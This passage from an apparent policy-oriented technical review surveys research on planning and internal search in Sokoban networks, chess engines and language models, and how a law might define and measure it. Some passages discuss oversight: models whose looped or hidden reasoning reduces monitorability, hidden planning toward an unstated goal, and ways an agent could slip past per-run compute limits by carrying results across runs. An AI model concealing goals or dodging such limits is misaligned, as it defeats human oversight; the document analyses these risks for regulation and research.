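The learned method sometimes works on larger levels. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage, which accepts only 10-by-10 grids including the outer walls, with simple probes. The adapted network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. It solved every level in a series of zigzags up to 15 by 15, and none larger. The later work traced such failures to activations that fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying some weights by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25, which is good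 evidence that the researchers understood this part of the mechanism.

Outside Sokoban, Bush and colleagues report preliminary probing evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, and *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) found planning-like behaviour in model-free networks that forage among predators with only a partial view of their surroundings. Neither study traces a mechanism nearly as fully as the Sokoban work does. Bush and colleagues say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

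Repeating the examination also takes judgement, even in Sokoban. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether the network forms internal plans. The agents had no internet access and didn't see the results of Bush and colleagues, which Du and Chung had divided into 11 findings. On average, the teams recovered 8.33 of the 11, or 75.8%. They did best at probing and worse at interventions, and they missed that routes grow from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered between 6% and 19%, apparently because early on they chose unsuitable things to probe for.

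These results are encouraging for repeatability, since a team without the answers could find most of them. But the agents worked on a network that researchers already knew was a promising case, and the weaker systems show that an examiner can easily miss a plan by probing for the wrong thing.

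## Tests for planning in language models

A language model's plan, unlike a Sokoban network's, could concern almost anything the model might write. Most studies therefore use tasks where a later word constrains the words before it, usually rhyming tasks.

### A rhyme word before its line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written this line word by word and selected a rhyme only at the end, which researchers call improvisation, or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written towards it.

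The researchers split the model's activations into features using a transcoder, an auxiliary network that approximates part of the model's computation with features that ideally each stand for one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and injected one for "green". This changed the last word of the line only when they did it at the newline.

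This is good causal evidence for that couplet, but it is less clear how general the finding is. Jacopin (2026) notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* that injecting a planned word into 25 other poems made the line end with that word 70% of the time, but the Anthropic team found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly because neither the model nor the transcoder is public and the study doesn't report how strongly the researchers steered the features.

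Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a newer method in which one copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 planned ahead to end a couplet with "rabbit". But descriptions can be wrong, so Anthropic tries to confirm them by other methods before relying on them.

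### Two formal tests

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) defines a test for planning that applies to a single feature at a single position in the text. The test has two conditions, future-token encoding and precursor influence.

Each feature has a direction d, the list of numbers that it adds to the model's activations when it is active. The researchers calculate which tokens d promotes most. If the top K tokens (10 in their examples) include one that the model writes later, the feature encodes that future token.

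To test for influence, they subtract a multiple of the direction from the activations h at that position and let the model write the text again:

h′ = h − αd

A feature that encodes a future token passes the test if intervening on it changes the next token, changes at least one token between the next token and the future token, and removes the future token from the output. If the feature affects the output only just before the model writes the future token, it counts as improvisation.

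In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) also set two conditions for planning. Forward planning means that a representation causes the model to write a particular word or concept at least two tokens later. Backward planning means that the same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for that word or concept. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this is probably not backward planning.

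Nainani and colleagues require only that suppressing the feature changes the words leading up to the planned word, while Hanna and Ameisen require those words to suit the planned word. Hanna and Ameisen are less strict about what is represented, accepting a concept such as a rhyming sound, where Nainani and colleagues require a specific token.

Neither test requires the model to compare alternatives or evaluate a sequence of actions. Although the researchers describe a model that passes as planning, it has shown lookahead, as Leela did, but not necessarily planning in the sense that applies to Sokoban.

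### Both tests on the carrot couplet

Suppose an inspector applies the test of Nainani and colleagues to the "rabbit" feature at Claude's newline. The feature meets the encoding condition if "rabbit" is among the ten tokens it promotes most. For the influence condition, the inspector compares the original line with the one Claude wrote after the suppression:

- His hunger was like a starving rabbit
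- His hunger was a powerful habit

The feature fails if the inspector treats "His" as the next token, because "His" is the same in both lines. It passes with "like" as the next token, because "like" becomes "a", the words after it change, and "rabbit" disappears. Nainani and colleagues run their test at every word of the line, and a rule that adopted their test would have to require that too.

Under the other test, forward planning is clear, because suppressing the feature removes "rabbit". Backward planning also looks likely, since "starving" suits a rabbit and "powerful" suits a habit, but this is a reader's judgement. An inspector could measure it by removing the last word from each line and counting how often the model fills in "rabbit" or "habit". If "like a starving" produced "rabbit" much more often than "a powerful" did, that would be evidence that the model picked the words leading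 up to the rhyme to fit it.

### A small model that mostly improvises

Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion weights, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They tested the predictions leading up to "habit" and found no feature that met both conditions. They then inspected the roughly 26,000 features involved in predicting "habit". Some responded to sounds such as "et", and others to phrases about compulsion such as "had to grab". Features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last moment. The researchers treat improvisation as a working hypothesis, which is reasonable because their method could have missed a plan.

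They also ran the test on 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. The test labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. One of the 13 was to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. Just before the model wrote "digits", a feature promoted "sort", which came next in the program. Suppressing that feature made the model start with "max" instead, and the resulting program never sorted the digits and failed its checks.

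Another case is less convincing. The model had to compute tetrahedral numbers and used the correct formula, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Nainani and colleagues traced a plan for the "2" in this formula back to a feature on the word "find", 18 tokens into the prompt. But this word seems to come before the prompt names tetrahedral numbers. If so, the feature can't depend on which formula the task needs, because language models of this kind process text from left to right. Suppressing the feature probably removed the "2" for a reason other than planning, even though the case passed the test.

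An earlier version of the model, not trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral task, it promoted both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, it wrote the correct formula. This is a little closer to search, because two candidates were competing, but the experiment doesn't show that the model scored them by their consequences.

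### "An" before "accountant"

A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant" and "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". Hanna and Ameisen used this as a simple test of planning. They wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 called for "an", and gave them to models from the Qwen-3 family.

The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always chose "a", the more common article. Larger models did better, and the smallest to choose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it had 14 billion weights. Finding the noun wasn't the smaller models' main problem, since even the smallest often produced the intended noun when given the correct article. Models above 4 billion weights did so more than 80% of the time.

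The model size at which this ability appears depends on the task. The model with 8 billion weights was already perfect on sentences that needed "is" rather than "are", as in "there is 1 dog". In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model chose "la" in more than about 60% of the cases that needed it.

The 14-billion-weight model had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote "a" or "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

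Hanna and Ameisen consider two objections to calling this planning. First, the "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly because the two words often occur together. They repeated the intervention with the model's other features held fixed, and the effect was much weaker, so a large part of the original effect must pass through other features, including ones that promote "a" or "an". Second, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. They reply that it behaves similarly with "there is 1 dog", which is harder to see as one unit.

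The first reply is good evidence that the model uses the upcoming noun to choose the article. The second is weaker because it relies on a different task. But even if both are right, only one of the two tests, taken literally, counts this standard example as planning. Nainani and colleagues' test can't, because it requires a change in at least one token *between* the next token and the future one, and nothing comes between "an" and "accountant".

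### Where the rhyme comes from

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. They collected 985 first lines and had the Qwen-3 models write the second. The largest model they tested this way, with 14 billion weights, rhymed about 60% of the time. Near the end of the second line, features that activate as a line ending approaches caused the model to attend to the first line and retrieve its rhyming sound, which is closer to improvisation than to what Claude did.

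They then intervened at the end of the first line, multiplying the features for its rhyming sound by −3 and adding those from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, then had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often from either line. The intervention had changed the earlier words in the second line, but those changes didn't clearly make the new rhyme more likely.

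Changes to the words in between would count towards passing Nainani and colleagues' test, but not Hanna and Ameisen's. A few couplets did contain features for specific upcoming words, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in ordinary stories, only about 10% of the largest model's outputs made sense and contained the word, with the preceding words adapted to fit it.

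Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the Plan?*. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged the activations for first lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for another, rather than using features. Adding 1.5 times this difference at the end of a new first line shifted the rhyme of the second. They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill the gap. All 23 models chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the second line contained some preparation for it. In a separate test with questions, pushing a model towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye" also shifted its choice between "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion weights.

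The disagreement comes partly from the standard of proof. A model can respond to such a push even if it usually picks the wrong article by itself, and Hanna and Ameisen also found traces of planning in models that performed poorly. In the gap-filling tests, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and applied no push, so the result had to come from the remaining words, whereas Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing towards the new rhyme, which could have hidden a small contribution from the words. However, the averaged activations may carry meaning as well as sound. Many words that rhyme with "night" concern light or darkness, so a push towards that rhyme might change the line's subject even if the model has not planned a specific word.

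In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where in the text a model stores the rhyme. They tested 14 open models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, simple probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the newline. To see whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in 67% of trials, and no other model did so in more than 7%. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line produced the switch in at least 75% of trials for the largest model of each family. Each figure rests on only five pairs of prompts, but the small sample does not easily explain so large a gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest.

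By itself, a successful swap at the last word is weak evidence of planning. The activations at that word represent the word the model has to rhyme with, so replacing them is much like changing the prompt. A model that looked back for a rhyme only when it reached the end of its own line would respond in the same way. In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, the rhyme information moves to the newline about halfway through the layers. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads.

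Jacopin also looked for Claude's mechanism in four small open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, and didn't find it. In one experiment with Gemma 2 2B, injecting a word at the newline made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't redirect the rhyme. In another, Jacopin replaced all the model's activations at the newline with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap, and this difference could easily be due to chance. Since this method doesn't use a transcoder, a missing feature can't explain the result. But the model could still attend to the unchanged last word, so the experiment only rules out a sizeable effect at the newline.

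| Study | Main evidence required | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | A feature encodes a future token and affects the words before it | Gemma-2-2B | None on the carrot couplet; 13 of 60 coding tasks |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes a later word and makes earlier words suit it | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion weights | Reliable "an" at 14 billion; little backward planning in couplets |
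| Maar and colleagues | A push changes the rhyme, and the second line helps to predict it | 23 open models | Some in every model |
| Ma and Rui | Swapping activations at the newline changes the rhyme | 14 open models | Only Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Steering or swapping at the newline changes the rhyme | Four small open models | None found |

These results conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest. Most models carry information about a rhyme forward, and it influences some of the words before it. Far fewer clearly select a rhyme at the newline, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no effect at the newline and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B showed a large one.

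### Reading the future of a story

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether probes that predict future content had found a plan. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. Probes could often predict the animal before the sentence began. But when the researchers replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with ones from a story that led to a different animal, the model wrote that other animal less than 10% of the time. The words before the animal's name also did little to narrow down which animal would follow, as in "a small, curious fox", where the description fits many animals.

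Some of what a probe detects may also be predictable from the text. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four open models write 2,000 stories and labelled more than 23,000 events by whether they changed a character, a relationship or the outside world. Probes predicted the type of event better than a guess based on how common each type was, up to at least four events ahead. But compared with predictors given only the story so far, the probes did better only on the next event. Without this second comparison, a researcher could mistake the predictability of a story for evidence that the model plans several events ahead.

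Jung and colleagues also pushed one model, OLMo, towards social events. Strong pushes raised the share of such events, with some loss of quality. Gemma didn't respond this way, although probes predicted its next event at least as well as OLMo's.

### Settings that can change the verdict

An inspector has to fix several settings before running any of these tests, and the researchers often chose them by trial and error.

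| Setting | Example from the studies | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K cut-off | A future token among the 10 most promoted | A higher K lets in more features that are only loosely related to the token |
| Recovery of the output | Enough features to reproduce at least 60% of the model's prediction | A lower figure leaves out more features that might contain a plan |
| Steering strength | 5 times the usual activation for articles; −3 and 7 times for couplets | A weak push may do nothing, and a strong one may produce nonsense |
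| Choice of feature | The planned word appears in 5 of the 10 texts that most activate the feature | A strict rule misses plans, and a loose one includes unrelated features |

Some doubtful cases pass even with a cut-off of 10. Nainani and colleagues found features that met both conditions although only one of each feature's ten tokens was a future token and the other nine were unrelated to the task.

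Jacopin measured how much some of these choices matter. Across seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the best steering strength ranged from 1 to 25. In one combination, injecting a different feature for the same rhyme raised the largest effect from 3.5 times the word's original probability to 33,860 times, but the final probability was still only 0.9%. Whether this effect counts as large therefore depends on whether the rule uses the ratio or the final probability.

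Simple coding mistakes can also reverse a finding. In an earlier analysis with Jacopin's software, rhyme features appeared to be active because the code read activations from the wrong point in the network. At the correct point, their activations were exactly zero. A regulator would therefore need to specify the software as well as the numbers, and have someone check the software.

### When the test returns no verdict

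Nainani and colleagues label some cases "can't say". One reason is that the future token already appears in the prompt, so the feature may only be responding to the prompt. In one coding task, suppressing a feature for the word "for" removed it from the program and changed the code before it, but "for" was also in the prompt. Another reason is that the intervention breaks the model. Suppressing a feature for an opening bracket in the tetrahedral task made the model output "the" over and over.

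In the coding study, the test returned neither planning nor improvisation for 60% of the tasks. Researchers can sensibly leave such cases out of their statistics, but an inspector has to decide how to count them. Counting them in the developer's favor would again reward developers whose models are hard to examine, while counting them against the developer would fail many harmless models.

The test excludes words that appear in the prompt, which is a particular problem for agents because users usually tell an agent its goal. If a user asks for a report that ends by recommending a supplier called Northgate, and the agent arranges the whole report to favour Northgate, the test can't label this as planning because the name is already in the prompt. The test works better for goals that nobody stated, which may matter more for safety. However, it looks for features that encode words the inspector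 has already seen the model write, so the inspector would first have to recognise such a goal in the output.

### Millions of checks and an approximate model

Testing every feature at every position isn't feasible. For a prompt of 100 tokens, Nainani and colleagues put the number of checks at about 4.2 million, but the figures they multiply (26 layers, 16,000 features and 100 tokens) give about 42 million. To reduce the number, they first keep only the features needed to recover 60% of the prediction, usually 20,000 to 30,000. They then discard those that encode no future token and group the rest by position and target, with about 50 features in a group. If none of the 25,000 features in a typical case were discarded, there would be 500 groups to test at several strengths for each predicted token. An answer of 1,000 tokens could therefore require up to half a million group tests.

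The filtering may also remove evidence of planning, because a feature outside the selected set is never tested, even if it has a small but real influence on a later word. The features come from auxiliary networks that only approximate the model. Nainani and colleagues took networks trained on Gemma without instruction tuning and applied them to the instruction-tuned version. They also examined only one of the two main components of each layer, leaving out attention.

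The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have a similar limitation. Their method adds a correction for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. It also holds the model's attention patterns fixed when tracing influence, so the resulting map omits any influence that passes through changes in attention. Interventions on the real model help confirm what the map shows, but they can't reveal a plan for which the transcoders have no feature.

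Hanna and Ameisen estimate that their experiments take about one day on a single high-end graphics processor, plus 3 terabytes of storage. That is affordable, but the estimate assumes that the transcoders already exist. Maar and colleagues point out that training the kind used on Claude takes days of computing even for a fairly small model. Open transcoders for large models are scarce, so an inspector would usually depend on the developer for them or pay to train new ones. Swapping activations, as Ma and Rui do, doesn't require transcoders, but it does require pairs of prompts that differ in the planned word and little else. These are easy to write when the plan is a rhyme, but much harder when it is a business strategy.

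### Would a law want to cover "an accountant"?

Hanna and Ameisen have a reasonable case for calling the choice of "an" planning, because a representation of a later word affects an earlier one, partly through intermediate steps. Their test can also distinguish this kind of lookahead fairly well from one kind of heuristic, which links "financial records" directly to "an". If the model used that heuristic, removing the "accountant" feature would make no difference.

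A legal ban on planning would be far too broad if it used Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions. Applied outside language models, they would cover a mail-merge program that writes job offers and has one grammatical rule. The program checks the first letter of the stored job title and prints "a" or "an" before the title. It meets both conditions because the stored title causes the later word and makes the earlier word suit it.

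Requiring a longer distance would exclude this program. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the newline on average, so a minimum of five tokens would exclude "an accountant" and include many planned rhymes. But no safety proposal is aimed at planned rhymes either. Counting tokens, like counting chess moves, also doesn't measure how far ahead in time the consequences are.

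Passing such a test would also not distinguish one advanced model from another if larger models keep getting better at planning ahead for words. Anthropic's evidence from Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that at least some recent commercial models can plan this way. A rule that covered every capable language model because they all passed would add little to a threshold based on training compute, and would cost much more to apply.

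Hanna and Ameisen are interested in unspoken planning because a model might use it to pursue a hidden goal without revealing the goal in its written reasoning. They found little complex planning of any kind in Qwen-3, and they don't propose their test as a legal boundary. Their experiments trace only words, but Hanna and Ameisen suggest that researchers could trace a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular recommendation, back to the representations that caused it. That would be closer to what a regulator needs, though someone would first have to identify the action in the model's activations.

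## Where internal search ends and external search begins

The experiments on chess, Sokoban and language models tested for search inside a trained network. Many AI systems also search in text that a model writes before it answers, or in ordinary code that runs the model hundreds of times. A definition of internal search therefore has to specify which of these places count as internal.

### One forward pass

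The simplest case is Leela's policy network, which chooses a move in one pass when the engine's search code is switched off. If the network searches, its candidates are lines of play, and their scores exist only as activations during that pass. A researcher can see the final move probabilities but needs probes and interventions to learn anything about the lines. Ma and Rui note the same problem in language models, where behavioural tests cannot detect planning in the activations.

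Jenner and colleagues showed that the network passes the lookahead test on hard puzzles. It is less clear whether it meets the other definitions. It may compare two lines of play in some positions, but nobody has found an objective function that would settle whether it is a mesa-optimizer. Any search it performs is internal under every definition of "internal".

### Hidden loops before any output

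Some networks run the same layers several times before they output anything, as the Sokoban network does before each move. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Ouro language models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights and run their layers up to four times for each token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 3.5 billion weights that repeats one block of layers, up to 50 times according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026).

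The approach has apparently reached commercial products. Mint's *Caution* reports that OpenAI's Astra, launched in September 2026, uses a version called recurrent depth, and that OpenAI said its ability to monitor the model had "decreased". The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* also reports that such models will reveal less of their thinking.

Extra loops give a network room to search but don't show that it does. The best evidence comes from much smaller networks. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, trained four-layer transformers on puzzles made of statements such as "A is B" and "B is C". In each puzzle, the network has to work out which of two candidates a chain of statements leads to from a given starting point. In one version, the network feeds its final activations back in as its next input, producing six hidden states,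 and then answers from those states alone. After training on chains of 3 to 6 links, this version did better than any other on chains of 7 to 12.

To find out how, the researchers made a twin of each puzzle by swapping two links at a chosen depth, so that the other candidate became correct. They then transplanted the twin's hidden state at one of the six steps. The transplant could change the answer from an early step if the swapped links were near the start of the chain, but only at later steps if they were further along. A network would show this pattern if it marked the items near the starting point first and worked outwards, much as breadth-first search does. The researchers traced the process to 8 of the network's 20 components. With only those 8 active in the loops, the network gave the same answer as the full network in 90.9% of longer puzzles, compared with 52.7% when the 8 were removed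 instead.

This network scores two candidates by working out what follows from the starting point, so it can reasonably be called searching. It isn't planning, and the lookahead test doesn't apply, because the puzzles involve no actions. Training produced the search, but the criterion for choosing is implicit in the parts that match candidates to marked items, so it is as doubtful a mesa-optimizer as the Sokoban network. An examiner can inspect the hidden state after every loop and, with Ouro, can also see which token the model would predict if it stopped there.

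It is unclear whether a search spread over several loops takes place within one forward pass. Zhu and colleagues say the layers are reused during the forward pass, but *LoopCoder-v2* counts every extra loop as a full forward pass through the shared block. A ban on search "within one forward pass" could cover such a search under the first description and miss it under the second.

The weights don't fix the number of loops either. After each loop, Ouro computes a probability λ of stopping there, and it stops after the first loop t at which

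1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₜ) ≥ q

If the first three probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.2 after one loop, 0.6 after two and 0.8 after three. The model stops after two loops if q is 0.5 and after three if q is 0.7. Whoever runs the model can change q without changing the weights, so a test result holds only for the value of q used in the test.

### Reasoning written out as text

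Other frontier models write their reasoning in English in a "scratchpad" before answering (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*). DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from 2025, often writes out one approach, finds a mistake and tries another. If a user asked such a model to route the delivery van, it might write that the Bridge route takes 7 minutes and the Market route 9, notice that the Bridge–Hospital road is closed, and choose the Market route.

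When a model writes out its search, an examiner can read the candidates in the text without a probe. The scores may be there too, as numbers or as remarks such as "this won't work". But the model produces each remark through forward passes, so part of the evaluation may still happen in the activations.

The closest match to a textbook search is in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, where Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on game data and then taught it to write out a search tree. The model lists moves with their estimated chances of winning, writes the positions that follow from the best ones, evaluates those positions, and outputs a final move. In one example, it initially ranked a losing move first, but found the only winning move after exploring its top three moves one step further. Its play got stronger as the trees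 got larger.

Schultz and colleagues call this "internal search" because no outside program controls it. Someone who uses "internal" to mean "in the activations" would call the same process external. A statute that used "internal" without defining it would invite disputes over which meaning applies.

The model searches and plans under the ordinary definitions. Its scores are more explicit than those in any of the trained networks described so far, because each is a token in the text. It therefore fits the mesa-optimizer definition well if the system includes the text, but less clearly if the system is only the network. The lookahead test is also easier to run, because an examiner can edit a written score, let the model continue, and see whether it picks a different move.

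That check is necessary because written reasoning can be misleading. Cheng and Zhang note that researchers have removed or replaced parts of it without hurting the final answer. They also trained one version of their network to write out the chain of statements before answering, and it did well on short chains but worst of all on long ones. When they changed the number of links into and out of the items next to the starting point, without changing the correct answer, the network's first written step often changed. That step depended largely on a rule of thumb based on counting links, even though the text looked like step-by-step reasoning.

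### Code that calls the network many times

Leela normally plays with Monte Carlo tree search, a program that explores possible continuations one at a time. Sandmann and colleagues describe how the work is divided. The network suggests which moves to explore and predicts the game's outcome from each position the search reaches, and the program decides where to look next. In the standard formula, it follows the move with the highest value of

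Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average predicted result after the move so far, P is the probability the network gave the move, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with Q = 0.55, P = 0.6 and 70 tries scores about 0.63. A move with Q = 0.50, P = 0.3 and 9 tries scores 0.80, so the program tries the second move next, even though the first has the higher average. When the search ends, the program usually plays the move it has tried most.

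The candidates and their scores are in the computer's ordinary memory, and an examiner can log every step. The predictions that go into Q still come from the network's forward passes, so a program that searches can contain a network that also looks ahead. The engine as a whole searches and plans. Like TreeQN, it is an optimizer by design, not a mesa-optimizer. Its code is also easy to retarget. Measures of optimization power and goal-directedness don't show whether the network or the code produced the result.

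The search code makes a chess engine much stronger. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, rated DeepMind's AlphaZero and Leela, which imitates it, with and without tree search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) did the same for a network trained on a small budget.

| Network | Elo rating without tree search | Elo rating with tree search | Size of search per move |
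|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations |
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations |
| Schultz and colleagues' model | 2,923 | 3,209 | 2,000 simulations |
| *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 searches |

Only the first two rows use the same rating scale. Leela's gain of 566 rating points means the version with search should score about 96% in a match against the version without it. The gains shrink as search increases, though. In the last row, the final tenfold increase added only 137 rating points.

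### Learning a search's answers

A network can also learn to predict a search's results without running the search. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of the engine about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict each estimate from the position and the move. The training data included Stockfish's estimates but not the lines of play it examined to produce them. Stockfish's search happens before training, and the trained network makes each prediction in one forward pass.

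The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish at the same 50 milliseconds per move. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so memorised positions can't explain the result. The gap was larger in full games, where the network was rated 2,299 and Stockfish 2,711. Those ratings imply that the network would take about 9% of the points against Stockfish, its teacher. In fast online games against people, it reached a rating of 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* avoids that label because online ratings run high and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

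This is good evidence that a network can reproduce much of a search's strength, but it doesn't show how. The network might look ahead internally, as Leela's does, or use a very large set of heuristics.

The program also does some search. It runs the network once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest prediction. Taken literally, the definition of search covers this loop. When the top five moves all have a predicted chance of winning above 99%, the program also uses Stockfish to choose among them.

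A later paper, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), trained a Leela network to choose a move in a single pass, without the loop, by copying the choices of Leela's tree search. If the search tries one move 300 times, another 80 times and a third 20 times, the network learns to give them probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5%. It reached a rating of 2,374, slightly above the 2,299 of Ruoss and colleagues' network, with about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* then trained a network of this type further by having it play itself without search, which raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9%.

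Training can similarly replace written reasoning with internal computation. Huxiu's *AI真能学会心算？* (2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and Princeton proved that a suitable method can teach a transformer, from a practical number of examples, to carry out reasoning steps in its hidden states instead of writing them down. They did not prove that this works for every kind of reasoning.

### What a ban on one side would leave in place

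A law that banned only internal search would still let developers put the search in code around the network. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, doing this added 1,593 points without changing the weights. If the law defined "internal" as "in the activations", developers could also train a model to write out its search as text.

If the law instead banned search code around networks, a developer could run the search in the laboratory, train a network on the results, and release only the network. Ruoss and colleagues' network lost about 400 rating points this way, but such a network may still be strong enough for a product. To prevent this, the law would also have to restrict search during training, which would prohibit the standard way of training networks like Leela's.

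Converting between external and internal search is probably harder outside board games. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on plentiful game data and on reliable engines to score the positions, and that nobody yet knows how to design a good scoring function for general conversation. In contract negotiation, for example, a network has no equivalent of Stockfish to imitate. Still, a law that bans only one of the two kinds of search may not remove the capability.

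### Counting inference runs

A drafter could try to avoid drawing the boundary by limiting inference compute, the total computation a system uses when it runs. Osogami argues that inference compute is much harder to regulate than training compute. Researchers know less about how capability grows with inference compute, and the relationship varies with the method, task and model.

It is also unclear what counts as one run. Several companies could run the same agent on the same problem, perhaps without knowing about each other. Tree search often involves randomness, so more runs make it more likely that one finds an excellent solution, or a harmful loophole. If each run has a 1% chance of finding the loophole and the runs are independent, 100 runs have a 63% chance of finding it at least once, even if every run stays within the limit.

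An agent can also store the results of one run and use them in the next, or retrieve results that another agent computed. Suppose a rule allows 1,000 network calls per decision. A scheduling system could make 1,000 calls on Monday, save the most promising plans, and continue from them with another 1,000 calls on Tuesday. An inspector who looked only at Tuesday's log would miss Monday's calls. Osogami adds that an agent could find a good sequence of steps by searching and then retrain its network to produce the whole sequence at once. The search would then be part of training, and later runs would appear to use little computation.

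Hidden loops make simple counts even less reliable. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) points out that Ouro goes through four loops for each token it outputs, which roughly quadruples the computation per token. A token limit would therefore allow Ouro about four times as much computation as a model of the same size without loops.

### Weights, deployed system or both

A rule that covers only the weights gives an examiner one fixed object to test before release. This suits open-weight models, whose developers can't control what code other people add. But the rule would make no distinction between a chess network rated 1,658 and the same network rated 3,251 with tree search, and it wouldn't cover settings such as Ouro's q.

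A rule about the deployed system can cover all four arrangements. Code and written reasoning are easier to inspect than activations, but if neither contains a search, the examiner still has to look inside the network. The rule would also cover Stockfish and the program that compares van routes unless it included a further condition, such as the capability condition Cohen and colleagues propose. It would often apply to the company that assembled the product instead of the one that trained the network, and a software update could change whether a system is covered.

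A rule that covers both internal and external search must specify how they combine. If it applies only when the network and the surrounding code both search, a developer can escape it by moving all the search into one of them. If it applies when either one searches, that loophole closes, but the rule becomes the broadest option. A more practical rule divides the duties, so that the developer tests the weights and the deployer keeps records of the settings, the written reasoning and the code. The EU's AI Act already has separate obligations for general-purpose models and for AI systems. A contract could also set the number of loops and network calls allowed for each decision.

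## Turning a definition into a threshold

A rule that names the parts of a system it covers still needs a way to decide whether a particular network meets the threshold. In the table below, "optimization power" means scoring above a fixed number of bits, and "planning" means meeting the three conditions of Bush and colleagues. The entries for language models cover their activations but not any reasoning they write as text.

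| System | Mesa-optimizer | Optimization power | Retargetability | Lookahead | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not covered: no candidates | Undetermined: depends on the baseline | Covered: the dial changes its goal | Not covered: predicts nothing | Not covered: forms no plans |
| Spam filter | Undetermined: may score two labels | Undetermined: about 1 bit a message, more if summed | Undetermined: depends on the goals tried | Not covered: predicts no future state | Not covered: forms no plans |
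| Hand-written chess program | Not covered: a programmer wrote the search | Undetermined: depends on the opponent | Undetermined: passes only if inspectors edit its code | Covered: works out replies | Covered: compares lines of play |
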